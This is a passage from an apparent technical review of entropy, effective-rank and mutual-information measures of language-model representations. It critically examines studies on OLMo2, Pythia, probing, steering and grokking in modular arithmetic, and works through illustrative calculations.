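1. Divide each token's vector by its length.
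2. Draw $m = 100$ random directions and use the same ones throughout.
3. Compute the cosine of the angle between the vector and each direction.
4. Divide the cosines by a small number $\varepsilon$, called the temperature, and apply softmax. This gives 100 positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight on the nearest direction.
5. Average the weights over all the tokens in the sample.
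6. Compute the Shannon entropy of the average weights and divide it by $\log m$, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

If $z$ is a vector, $w_i$ a random direction and $\bar q_i$ the average weight on that direction, the calculation is

$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z,w_j)/\varepsilon)}, \qquad H(Z) = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_i \bar q_i\log \bar q_i.$$

The value for a whole model is the average over its layers.

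The temperature matters because random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. A typical cosine in $D$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.016 when $D$ is 4,096. Suppose there were three directions, with cosines of 0.01, 0 and −0.01. At a temperature of 1, the weights would be about 34%, 33% and 33%, so the nearest direction would get hardly more weight than the others. At a temperature of 0.005, they would be 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

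Conklin and colleagues choose the temperature so that the estimator's range matches the range of the quantity it estimates. To a good approximation, this gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2D\ln m}}.$$

For 4,096 dimensions and 100 directions, the temperature is $1/\sqrt{2\times 4{,}096\times 4.605}$, or about 0.005. The typical cosine and the temperature both scale as $1/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, so their ratio stays the same as $D$ changes. Conklin's thesis had instead multiplied every cosine by 100, regardless of $D$.

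| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Calibrated temperature | Typical cosine divided by that temperature | Typical cosine multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.029 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

With the fixed multiplier, longer vectors have more even weights and therefore higher entropy. In the thesis, the entropy of whole layers rose with the size of the Pythia models. Their vectors ranged from 128 to 5,120 numbers, so vector length could explain part of the rise. Conklin also compared the models on pieces of 32 numbers each, which avoids the problem.

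Conklin tested soft entropy on samples from random bell-shaped distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, whose differential entropy is known exactly. Binning generally underestimated the entropy, and clustering overestimated it. Soft entropy gave values between the two and was slightly less accurate than clustering. These results only partly support using soft entropy on language models, because the models' vectors have many more dimensions and may not follow a bell-shaped distribution.

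Cosines are also practical because the researcher can fix the reference directions in advance, whereas a method based on distances would first have to measure how far the vectors extend. Conklin and colleagues also cite evidence that a vector's length, which cosines ignore, mostly reflects how common a word is. Ignoring length also means that a BOS token with a massive activation counts for no more than any other token.

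### Information about the surrounding text

To measure mutual information, Conklin and colleagues label each vector with the text around it. For the vector at "sat" in "the cat sat on the mat", the labels are:

| Width of the label | Preceding text, $X$ | Following text, $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Token | sat | on |
| Bigram | cat sat | on the |
| Trigram | the cat sat | on the mat |

The vector is the same in every row. Only the way the researcher groups it with other vectors changes. For the bigram "cat sat", the researcher collects the vectors at every "sat" that follows "cat", averages their weights and computes the entropy. The mutual information is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within these groups, with common labels counting for more:

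$$I(X;Z) = H(Z)-\sum_x p(x)\,H(Z|X=x).$$

A small example has two equally common tokens and two reference directions. Vectors for one token have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and vectors for the other have weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The average weights are equal, so the overall entropy is 1 bit. The entropy for each token is 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information. The Shannon information is 1 bit, because each vector identifies its token with certainty. The estimate is lower because the soft weights spread each vector across both directions.

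The estimate is exactly the information that a direction gives about the label when it is picked at random from the 100 directions, with a vector's weights as the probabilities. Apart from sampling error, it therefore cannot exceed either the information the vector gives about the label or log₂ 100, which is 6.6 bits. The practical limit is lower because even a single vector divides its weight among several directions. With the calibrated temperature, the entropy of one vector's weights is roughly 3 bits, so the estimate can reach only about 3.6 bits.

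Ideally, $X$ would be the entire preceding text, but most long passages occur only once in a sample. Conklin and colleagues therefore use short labels. They consider estimates for tokens, bigrams and trigrams reliable because they begin to converge by 5,000 texts, and their main sample has 10,000 texts of at most 512 tokens. They use labels of the same width for the following text because later positions can attend to a vector, so training adjusts it to help predict later tokens as well as the next one.

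Each wider label contains the narrower one, so subtraction shows what the extra context adds. If $x_t$ is the current token and $x_{t-1}$ the one before it,

$$I(Z;x_{t-1}|x_t) = I(Z;x_{t-1},x_t)-I(Z;x_t).$$

By this measure, most of the information in the OLMo2 models concerns the current token and the three before it. The 1-billion-parameter model has more information about the current token, and less about its context, than the larger models.

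### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

In OLMo2 7B, the hidden representations first gained information about the following text. They then lost information about the preceding text, starting at about the time the loss began to level off. Conklin and colleagues call these phases expansion and compression. The pattern was the same on other datasets, with 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when every label counted equally.

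The information the model lost during compression depended on the width of the labels. With single-token labels, information about the preceding text fell while information about the following text held steady, as the information bottleneck theory predicts. With trigram labels, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because preceding and following text have similar statistics, so a model can hardly discard information about one without losing information about the other. An image classifier does not have this problem, because images and labels are different kinds of data.

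OLMo2 32B also expanded and then compressed. OLMo2 1B expanded, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the paper's line for optimal compression. SmolLM2 1.7B, from another family, also failed to approach the line. The paper concludes that a model may need a minimum number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

The Pythia models complicate this conclusion, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed and the 6.9-billion-parameter model did not. Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. Conklin and colleagues suggest that this left the smaller Pythia model with less to compress and the larger one undertrained. Both explanations are plausible, but together they can account for almost any result. The checkpoints of OLMo2 7B could help test the explanation for the larger model. If OLMo2 7B had already begun to compress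 by 300 billion tokens, a shortage of tokens alone would not explain why Pythia 6.9B was still expanding.

### Comparing 47 finished models

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families. They correlated each model's information measures with its combined score on six benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the combined score |
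|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Information about the next token divided by information about the current token | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The paper calls the ratio in the third row "optimality". Preference information is the mutual information between a model's vectors and the label "preferred" or "rejected". The paper estimates it from prompts that each have two answers, one of which human raters preferred.

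A model's size could affect both its score and its representations. The paper's plots therefore also give partial correlations, which remove the part that parameter count can explain. If $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between a measure and the score, and $r_{xs}$ and $r_{ys}$ are their correlations with size, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy\cdot s} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xs}r_{ys}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xs}^2)(1-r_{ys}^2)}}.$$

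Adjusting for size can change the correlation substantially. If size correlated at 0.6 with both the measure and the score, for example, the adjustment would reduce a correlation of 0.52 between them to 0.25, and one of 0.76 to about 0.63. Any claim that compression predicts performance beyond size should therefore be based on the partial correlation. Other differences between model families can remain after this adjustment. Models from one family often share data and training methods, so 47 models provide fewer than 47 independent observations.

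Conklin's thesis compares 25 BERT models that differ only in their random starting weights. Models with a larger share of information about context were better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with a correlation of 0.41. Models with a larger share of information about single tokens were better at judging sentiment, with a correlation of 0.25. Overall entropy had no significant correlation with either task. But Conklin counted five fine-tuned copies of each model as separate observations, and a correlation of 0.25 would not be statistically significant across 25 independent models.

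The ratio did not predict instruction following. Its correlation with IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether answers obey requirements such as a word count, was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for preference information. Conklin and colleagues explain that compression of web text reflects general knowledge and reasoning, whereas models learn to follow instructions mainly after pretraining. Further training raised preference information in Llama and Gemma 3 models but had no consistent effect in earlier Gemma models.

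Preference information also predicted scores in mathematics and factual knowledge. The paper suggests this is because the preferred answers are often more relevant or more correct. If so, preference information partly measures whether a model can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is close to what the benchmarks test.

Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which checkpoint to keep, but have not yet tested this. As with RankMe, the evidence so far comes from finished models.

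### Whether the compression is optimal

In the information bottleneck theory, the exact limit is a curve of the best trade-offs between information about $X$ and information about $Y$, and it depends on how well $X$ predicts $Y$. Conklin and colleagues tried to compute it with an iterative algorithm, using word statistics from 300,000 sentences, but the algorithm converged only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. They use a straight line instead:

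$$I(Y;Z) = I(X;Z).$$

On this line, each bit of information about the preceding text gives one bit about the following text, so the ratio is 1. They argue that the exact curve also follows a straight line until the representation contains all the information that $X$ gives about $Y$. With the largest vocabulary they could handle, this happened at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas no model exceeded 0.15 for single tokens. But they acknowledge that the exact limit generally lies below the line.

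The gap can be large. Let $X$ be a fair coin toss, and let $Y$ be a copy of it that is wrong 11% of the time. $X$ contains 1 bit of information, but only 0.5 bits about $Y$. A representation that keeps all of $X$ has a ratio of 0.5, and no representation of $X$ can have a ratio above about 0.61. A ratio near 1 is possible only for features that carry over almost perfectly from $X$ to $Y$, such as whether a text is in English or Spanish.

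If the estimates were exact and the line were a true limit, a model close to the line would be close to optimal, because the exact limit would lie between the model and the line. But a model can also get close to the line in two other ways.

The line is not a strict limit when the labels are short. The data processing inequality guarantees that a vector falls on or below it only if the vector depends on $Y$ through $X$ alone. With short labels, $X$ is just the last few tokens, but the vector can draw on all the text before them. A vector that ignored the current token and stored only a prediction of the next one, based on earlier sentences, could have more information about the next token than about the current one, which would put it above the line.

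Rare labels can also push the ratio towards 1. If every preceding and following quadgram occurred only once in the sample, each group would contain a single vector. The average entropy within groups would then be the same for both sets of labels, so the two mutual information estimates would be equal and the ratio would be 1, even for an untrained network. Real samples are less extreme, but wider labels are rarer, and Conklin and colleagues found that models lie closer to the line with wider labels. Some quadgram estimates cross the line, which they attribute to sparse data and to the models already being close to it. Testing an untrained network on the same texts and labels would show how much of the closeness comes from the sample.

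The token-level ratio, which has a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark scores, is the least affected by rare labels. It can be useful for comparing models even if the line is not the true limit.

Soft entropy can also give a lower estimate of information when the vectors remain distinct. The estimator does not subtract the average vector, so vectors that share a strong common direction receive similar weights. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.99, their scores before the softmax typically differ by only a tenth as much as those of perpendicular vectors. If training strengthened such a direction, the estimated information about both preceding and following text would tend to fall, as it did for trigrams in OLMo2 7B. A common direction is less likely to explain the token-level result, because information about the next token held steady.

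The estimator also misses any information a model stores in the length of its vectors, which is another reason not to treat the estimates as the total information in a representation.

In OLMo2 7B and 32B, the blurred information about nearby text rises and then falls, and the token-level ratio is higher in models that perform better. These results do not show how far the models are from the true limit, so they do not establish that the compression is optimal.

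### The disagreement over Pythia-6.9B

Conklin and colleagues report that Pythia-6.9B was still expanding late in training, whereas Li and colleagues report that effective rank fell late in training across the Pythia models. Effective rank and SciQ accuracy were most negatively correlated in Pythia-6.9B, at −0.885, which is consistent with effective rank falling across many checkpoints while accuracy rose.

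OLMo2 1B shows a similar mismatch. Its effective rank rose and then fell, but on the information plane it did not achieve sustained compression. The two studies measured different things:

| | Conklin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Mutual information with nearby text | Effective rank |
| Tokens | All tokens | Last token of each text |
| Layers | Average of all layers | Last layer in the main curves |
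| Vector length | Ignored | Counts |
| Late in the training of Pythia-6.9B | Expansion | Contraction |

The disagreement could arise just from measuring different quantities. On the information plane, "expansion" means that the vectors contain more information about the text, not that they spread out in more directions. In the following example, two words are equally common and each has two vectors. The four reference directions point right, up, left and down. The temperature is so low that all of a vector's weight goes to the nearest direction, or is split equally between the two nearest if those are equally near.

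| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for "cat" | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) |
| Vectors for "dog" | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) |
| Effective rank | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Soft entropy | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Mutual information with the word | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |

Vectors for the same word move closer together, which lowers the effective rank but makes different words easier to tell apart. A study measuring effective rank would therefore correctly report contraction, while one measuring how easily words can be told apart would correctly report expansion.

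The choice of tokens could also matter, because an average over all tokens includes many early positions with little context. Averaging over layers could hide a late contraction in the last layer if layers change at different times, but this explanation is weaker because Li and colleagues found the three phases in intermediate layers too.

Conklin's thesis gives a closer comparison, because it also reports overall soft entropy, which measures spread and needs no labels. In five training runs of Pythia-410M, this entropy fell quickly, rose, and then fell again late in training, in the same order as the three phases of effective rank. BERT showed no late fall. The agreement for Pythia-410M suggests the two methods can give similar curves when both measure spread.

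A researcher could settle the question for Pythia-6.9B by computing effective rank, overall soft entropy and mutual information from the same vectors at every checkpoint. Repeating this for last tokens and for all tokens, and for each layer separately, would show which difference between the studies reverses the late trend.

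## Testing whether a change in the curve reflects learning

Agreement on which way a curve moves would still leave open whether the movement matters to the model.

### Large variance, little effect

When Li and colleagues removed the 10 directions with the largest eigenvalues from Pythia-1B, it answered SciQ's four-choice questions about as well as before. They found the same with five other models, and when they removed 50 directions.

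| Model | Accuracy unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
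| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

Removing the top directions never changed accuracy by more than 1.1 percentage points. When only the top ten directions were kept, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Even a measure that includes the whole spectrum, as Li and colleagues recommend, can mislead, because effective rank weights each direction by its share of the variance. Suppose a representation has 4,096 dimensions and its eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent of 1. The ten largest directions then account for a third of the variance. If training doubled the variance along those ten and changed nothing else, effective rank would fall from about 430 to about 195. This would look like strong compression, but the model might answer SciQ questions as well as before.

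The experiment does not show that the top directions are useless. SciQ accuracy depends only on which answer gets the highest score, so a direction that raises all four scores equally would not affect it, though it could matter for predicting ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Delisle and Tan raised the loss sharply by flattening one dominant direction. Keeping only ten directions is also a much larger change than removing ten, which leaves thousands, and any ten might fail on their own. Repeating both tests with ten random directions would show how much of the result is specific to the largest ones.

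### Correlations with performance

Supporters of these measures often point to correlations with task scores. Skean and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia-410M and reported strong relationships between all their measures and performance on text tasks. The relationship was strongest for DiME, which compares altered copies of the same text. They used distance correlation, which is 0 for independent quantities and close to 1 for strongly dependent ones, even if the relationship is curved. Distance correlation has no sign, so a high value could mean that layers with higher entropy do better or that they do worse.

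Depth could produce such a relationship by itself. If task scores rise to the middle of a 24-layer model and then fall, while entropy falls to the middle and then rises, the two will correlate strongly. But task scores will also correlate strongly with a layer's distance from the nearer end of the network, which a researcher can calculate without running the model. Researchers should treat entropy as an explanation only if it predicts the scores better than this distance does. In four of the five vision models that Skean and colleagues studied, both accuracy and invariance rose with depth, which would also produce a strong correlation even if the two were not otherwise connected.

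Comparing checkpoints of one layer holds depth fixed but makes training time a confounder, since most abilities improve as training goes on. Finished models, like those in the 47-model study of compression, differ in size and training recipe. A cleaner comparison would use the same layer at the same training step in many runs that differ only in their random starting weights.

The direction of an entropy change can be a poor guide to whether a model has learned. Skean and colleagues compared Llama3-8B with two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to represent whole texts. Both versions were better than the original at giving similar representations to altered copies of a text. But prompt entropy was higher than the original's in the version trained without labels, and lower in the version that also had supervised training.

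They also found higher prompt entropy in Qwen 2.5-Math than in Qwen 2.5, and suggest that training on step-by-step reasoning helps a model preserve context. But the maths model also had extra pretraining on mathematics, and no experiment tested whether the higher entropy helped it reason.

### What a probe can extract

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a specific property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden representation. They then measure its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy can mislead, because a flexible probe may memorise which label belongs to which word.

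Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks to detect this. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and a probe of the same design is trained to predict those labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property, such as part of speech, minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose part-of-speech accuracy falls from 90% to 88% between two checkpoints, while control accuracy falls from 85% to 60%. Selectivity then rises from 5 to 28 points, because the probe can no longer identify individual words as easily but can still tell their part of speech.

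Accuracy also ignores how hard the probe had to work. Minimum description length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. In one version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, trains a probe on it, uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and $n_1$ examples in the first of $B$ blocks, the total is

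$$L = n_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{B-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first $i$ blocks. Consider 1,000 labels with two equally common values. If a probe becomes 95% accurate after 50 examples, and its stated confidence matches its accuracy, the remaining labels cost about 0.29 bits each and the total is about 320 bits. If it needs 500 examples, the total is about 640 bits. Final accuracy is the same, but the first representation makes the property much easier to learn.

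Usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined in 2020, expresses a similar idea as a form of mutual information. It restricts the decoder to a chosen family of predictors $\mathcal V$, for example all linear classifiers:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y|Z).$$

The first term is the lowest average prediction loss, in bits, that the family can achieve without using the representation $Z$, and the second is the lowest it can achieve using $Z$.

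In the earlier example of two cats and two dogs on a line, suppose the decoder may make only one cut. If the labels run cat, cat, dog, dog, the usable information is 1 bit. If they run cat, dog, cat, dog, the best cut isolates one animal at the end and leaves the other three mixed, which gives only 0.31 bits. Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. Usable information can therefore rise when training rearranges a layer without adding Shannon information, and this rearrangement is often what "learning" means for a hidden layer. The value depends on the chosen family of decoders, so the researcher has to use the same family at every checkpoint.

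Probes can find only the properties that someone thought to test. Sparse dictionary methods instead describe each representation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers interpret the features by looking at the texts that activate them. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several checkpoints together, so it can show when a feature appears or fades. Ge and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to follow features through language-model pretraining. Most features began to form around the same point, and more complex ones emerged later. Crosscoders can suggest what changed during a fall in entropy, but they may miss features, so not finding one is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

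### What the model uses

A probe may detect a property that the model does not use. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports an example involving output entropy. Output entropy is a model's uncertainty about the next token and differs from the entropy of its hidden representations.

Researchers sorted the hidden representations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into groups by output entropy and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, so the model's uncertainty was easy to read from its representations. The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its hidden representations while it ran. If the model used this curve to set its uncertainty, moving the representations towards a higher-entropy group should have raised output entropy by about the difference between the groups, giving a slope close to 1. The slopes were 0.011 on chat text and 0.035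 on web text. Over a range of 0.93 nats, output entropy moved by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats.

Steering along a different curve, for how surprising the latest token was, did change output entropy by roughly the expected amount. But the two experiments used different settings. G. and Lindsey steered layers 0 to 39 by half the distance to each group's average for surprise, and layers 4 to 20 by one and a half times the distance for entropy. Repeating both experiments with the same layers and strength would show how much of the difference in results comes from the representations.

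In another experiment, G. and Lindsey separated the directions that matter for a behaviour from the rest. The model had to judge whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They could reverse its verdict by replacing stored information about the user's question with information from a related question. They split the resulting change into a part along the entropy and surprise directions and a part along all other directions. The first part left the verdict unchanged, while the second reproduced the full effect.

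The same method could test an entropy curve. A researcher would find the directions whose share of the variance changed most between two checkpoints, then intervene first on only those directions and next on only the others. If only the second intervention changed the model's behaviour, that behaviour would come from directions other than the ones that moved the curve.

### Grokking as a test case

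It is easier to judge whether a measure detects learning if we know exactly what the network learned. Modular addition is one of the few tasks for which researchers know this. The network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$, as on a 12-hour clock. Small networks often memorise the training examples quickly but get new ones right only thousands of steps later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

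Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for $p = 113$:

1. It turns each number into an angle, represented by a sine and a cosine.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ to get those of their sum.
3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, with $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, and adds the scores for several values of $k$, called frequencies.

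With $p=5$ and $k=1$, each unit is an angle of 72 degrees. For 3 + 4, the angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position on the circle as 144 degrees, or 2 units. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and the answers 0 and 4 score −0.81. When $p$ is 113, neighbouring answers get almost the same score at $k=1$, so the network uses several frequencies to tell them apart.

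The main network relied on five frequencies. Removing them reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Nanda and colleagues then tracked the loss during training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. Both losses changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The network had built the algorithm gradually, and test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

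Representing five frequencies takes ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each frequency. An effective rank near 10 would therefore fit the known algorithm, but ten arbitrary directions with the same variances would give the same value. Identifying the algorithm required testing for sines and cosines.

#### Synergy between neurons

An early attempt to detect grokking without such knowledge used the O-information, which compares shared information with information that only a group of variables carries together. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, computed it for groups of neurons:

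$$\Omega = (n-2)H(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j)-H(Z_{-j})\big],$$

where $Z_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $Z_j$. Three copies of one coin toss give $1+3(1-1)=1$ bit, and the positive value indicates redundancy. For two independent coins and a third variable that records whether they match, the result is $2+3(1-2)=-1$ bit. The negative value indicates synergy, because any two of the variables determine the third but no single one says anything about another.

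Networks that later generalised showed an early peak in synergy, and networks with too much weight decay to generalise had lower synergy. Clauw and colleagues caution that predicting generalisation from synergy still needs to be checked on more models and with statistical tests. When they trained the synergistic neurons alone, those neurons learned the task, but in some networks the remaining neurons did nearly as well. Their estimator also assumes that the variables have a Gaussian relationship after each is rescaled, so it depends only on the correlations between them. In the matching coins example, all the correlations are zero, so the estimator would miss the synergy completely.

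#### Spectral entropy before generalisation

Among recent studies, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* comes closest to linking one of these measures with a specific learned structure. It tracked normalised matrix-based entropy in the last hidden representation of a one-layer, 128-dimensional transformer trained on addition with $p=97$. On average, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to 0.61 by the time test accuracy reached 99%, equivalent to effective rank falling from 44 to 19.

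In all ten runs, entropy fell sharply before generalisation, by 1,020 steps on average out of about 14,360. Test accuracy could already have been rising by then, because the study dates generalisation from 99% accuracy. The paper also says that entropy crossed a threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in every run. But 0.609 is the average entropy at generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so in some runs entropy was still above the threshold. On a task with permutations instead of addition, the study detected a sharp fall in advance in only five of ten runs, which it attributes to their short training times.

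The study then measured how well the main directions of the representation matched sines and cosines of the correct answer. The match improved as entropy fell, with an average correlation of −0.82 across five runs before generalisation. This connects the curve to the known algorithm far more directly than a correlation with accuracy would. But part of the correlation arises because both quantities change steadily with training time.

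A control with another architecture shows that the fall in entropy does not identify the algorithm. In a network without attention, trained with $p=41$, entropy fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.15. Test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, and the match with sines and cosines stayed at about 0.05. Someone who saw only the entropy curve would have wrongly predicted that this network would generalise.

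The researchers also tried to prevent the fall in entropy by mixing 10% of another example's representation into each one during training, which delayed generalisation by 5,020 steps. When they also kept the size of the weights on its usual course, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 networks generalised. They take this as evidence that the fall in entropy drives generalisation, but they acknowledge that mixing could have side effects.

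Those side effects may be the whole explanation. For independent examples with covariance $\Sigma$, the mixed representations have a covariance of

$$0.9^2\,\Sigma+0.1^2\,\Sigma=0.82\,\Sigma.$$

Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so their shares and the normalised entropy stay the same. Mixing does not raise entropy directly, but it gives each example a trace of another example's answer. This makes the task harder to learn and could delay both the fall in entropy and generalisation. All ten networks in the first mixing experiment eventually generalised, although the paper reports that mixing kept entropy above the threshold.

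The headline error of about 4% overstates the curve's precision as a forecast because it applies to the last step before generalisation. The paper gives a range of about ±6,000 steps for predictions in a single run. Entropy predicted the remaining time better than weight size or training accuracy, but the comparison did not include the simplest alternative, the number of steps already taken.

#### Compression after generalisation

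*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found the opposite order in a different part of the network, the embedding matrix, which holds the initial vector for each number. Truong, who also led the spectral-entropy study, found that in two-layer networks without attention, the matrix's effective rank kept falling for a median of 17,000 to 18,000 steps after the networks generalised. These networks did learn modular arithmetic, so the earlier network's failure cannot be a general limit of networks without attention.

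Some of the fastest networks had an effective rank of about 50 when they generalised and about 7 at the end of training, so a single measurement at generalisation would have overstated the final value several times over. It would also have hidden a difference between two networks with different settings for the size of the weights. Their effective ranks were 46 and 48 at generalisation, but the first fell only to about 42, while the second fell to 12. The first network had only partly generalised, reaching about 99% accuracy.

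The timing depended on the architecture. Truong calculated how much of the total fall was complete when the network generalised:

$$\text{fraction complete}=\frac{r_{\text{start}}-r_{\text{generalisation}}}{r_{\text{start}}-r_{\text{final}}}.$$

The fraction of the total fall in effective rank that had happened by generalisation was 0.87 in a transformer without layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a step processes it, and 0.25 in one with it. If effective rank fell from 50 to 10 overall, it would be about 15 at generalisation without layer normalisation and 40 with it. Truong used few runs for this comparison, so the exact fractions are uncertain. Still, we can't safely assume that a rule such as "generalisation follows compression" holds in one architecture because it holds in another.

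The final value of the curve may be temporary. In some runs, effective rank settled at about 22 after generalisation and much later fell to about 4 as the weights grew. A researcher needs to check that the curve has levelled off before treating its final value as converged.

### Language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used an entropy, effective-rank or mutual-information curve to pick out a specific new behaviour in a language model trained on ordinary text, and then confirmed the link with an intervention. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* lists a test on Pythia models as future work. Li and colleagues came nearest when they saw TriviaQA accuracy rise as effective rank fell. But TriviaQA covers many kinds of factual knowledge, and the match in timing does not show which of them, if any, changed the geometry.

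### Diagnosing a fall between two checkpoints

Suppose a researcher wants to test a similar claim. The effective rank of one layer has fallen from 101 to 11 between two checkpoints, and the researcher suspects that the model has learned to track whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher would start with the checks that take the least work.

The text has a BOS token and 500 others. At the early checkpoint, all the vectors have length 1, and those of the 500 tokens are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. At the late checkpoint, the 500 vectors are spread evenly over 50 perpendicular directions, and those along ten of these directions have tripled in length. The BOS vector, which is perpendicular to all the others, has grown to length 36.

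| Measurement | Early effective rank | Late effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 101 | 11 |
| Without the BOS token | 100 | 28 |
| Without the BOS token, all vectors the same length | 100 | 50 |

Leaving out the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, an outlier, removes much of the fall in the curve. The researcher also looks for other tokens with unusually long vectors, since BOS is not always the only one.

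**Norm growth.** The vectors of some remaining tokens also grew more than others. When the researcher rescales all the vectors to the same length, a fall from 100 to 50 remains, which reflects a real change in their directions. With a Gaussian kernel, the researcher would also repeat the measurement at several relative widths.

The researcher repeats the corrected measurement on other texts. Effective rank halves on novels and news articles, as it did on the original texts, but falls only from 80 to 78 on computer code. The researcher can now claim that effective rank halves on prose, which is consistent with a change related to grammar but also with many other explanations.

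**Other seeds.** Five training runs differ only in their random starting weights. By the late checkpoint, effective rank on prose has fallen to between 48 and 53 in four of them but is still 97 in the fifth. The fall is common but not inevitable, and the fifth run is a useful comparison for the other four.

A linear probe predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. Selectivity, the accuracy on this task minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels, rises from about 14 to 35 points in the four runs where effective rank fell, and from 15 to 34 in the fifth. The property has become easier to extract in all five runs.

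In an intervention, the researcher removes the direction that the probe uses and tests whether the model still chooses the right verb form, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Accuracy drops from 94% to about 60% in every run, while removing a random direction with the same variance leaves it at 93%, so the models use the probe's direction to choose the verb.

All five models learned to track the subject, including the one whose effective rank barely changed, so a fall in effective rank is not a reliable sign of that ability. The link would be more plausible if that fifth model had failed to learn it. In that case, the researcher could train new models with a penalty that keeps the 100 directions apart and see whether they still learn to choose the right verb. As the mixing experiment showed, this experiment would also need a control that makes training equally difficult without changing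 the spread of the representations.
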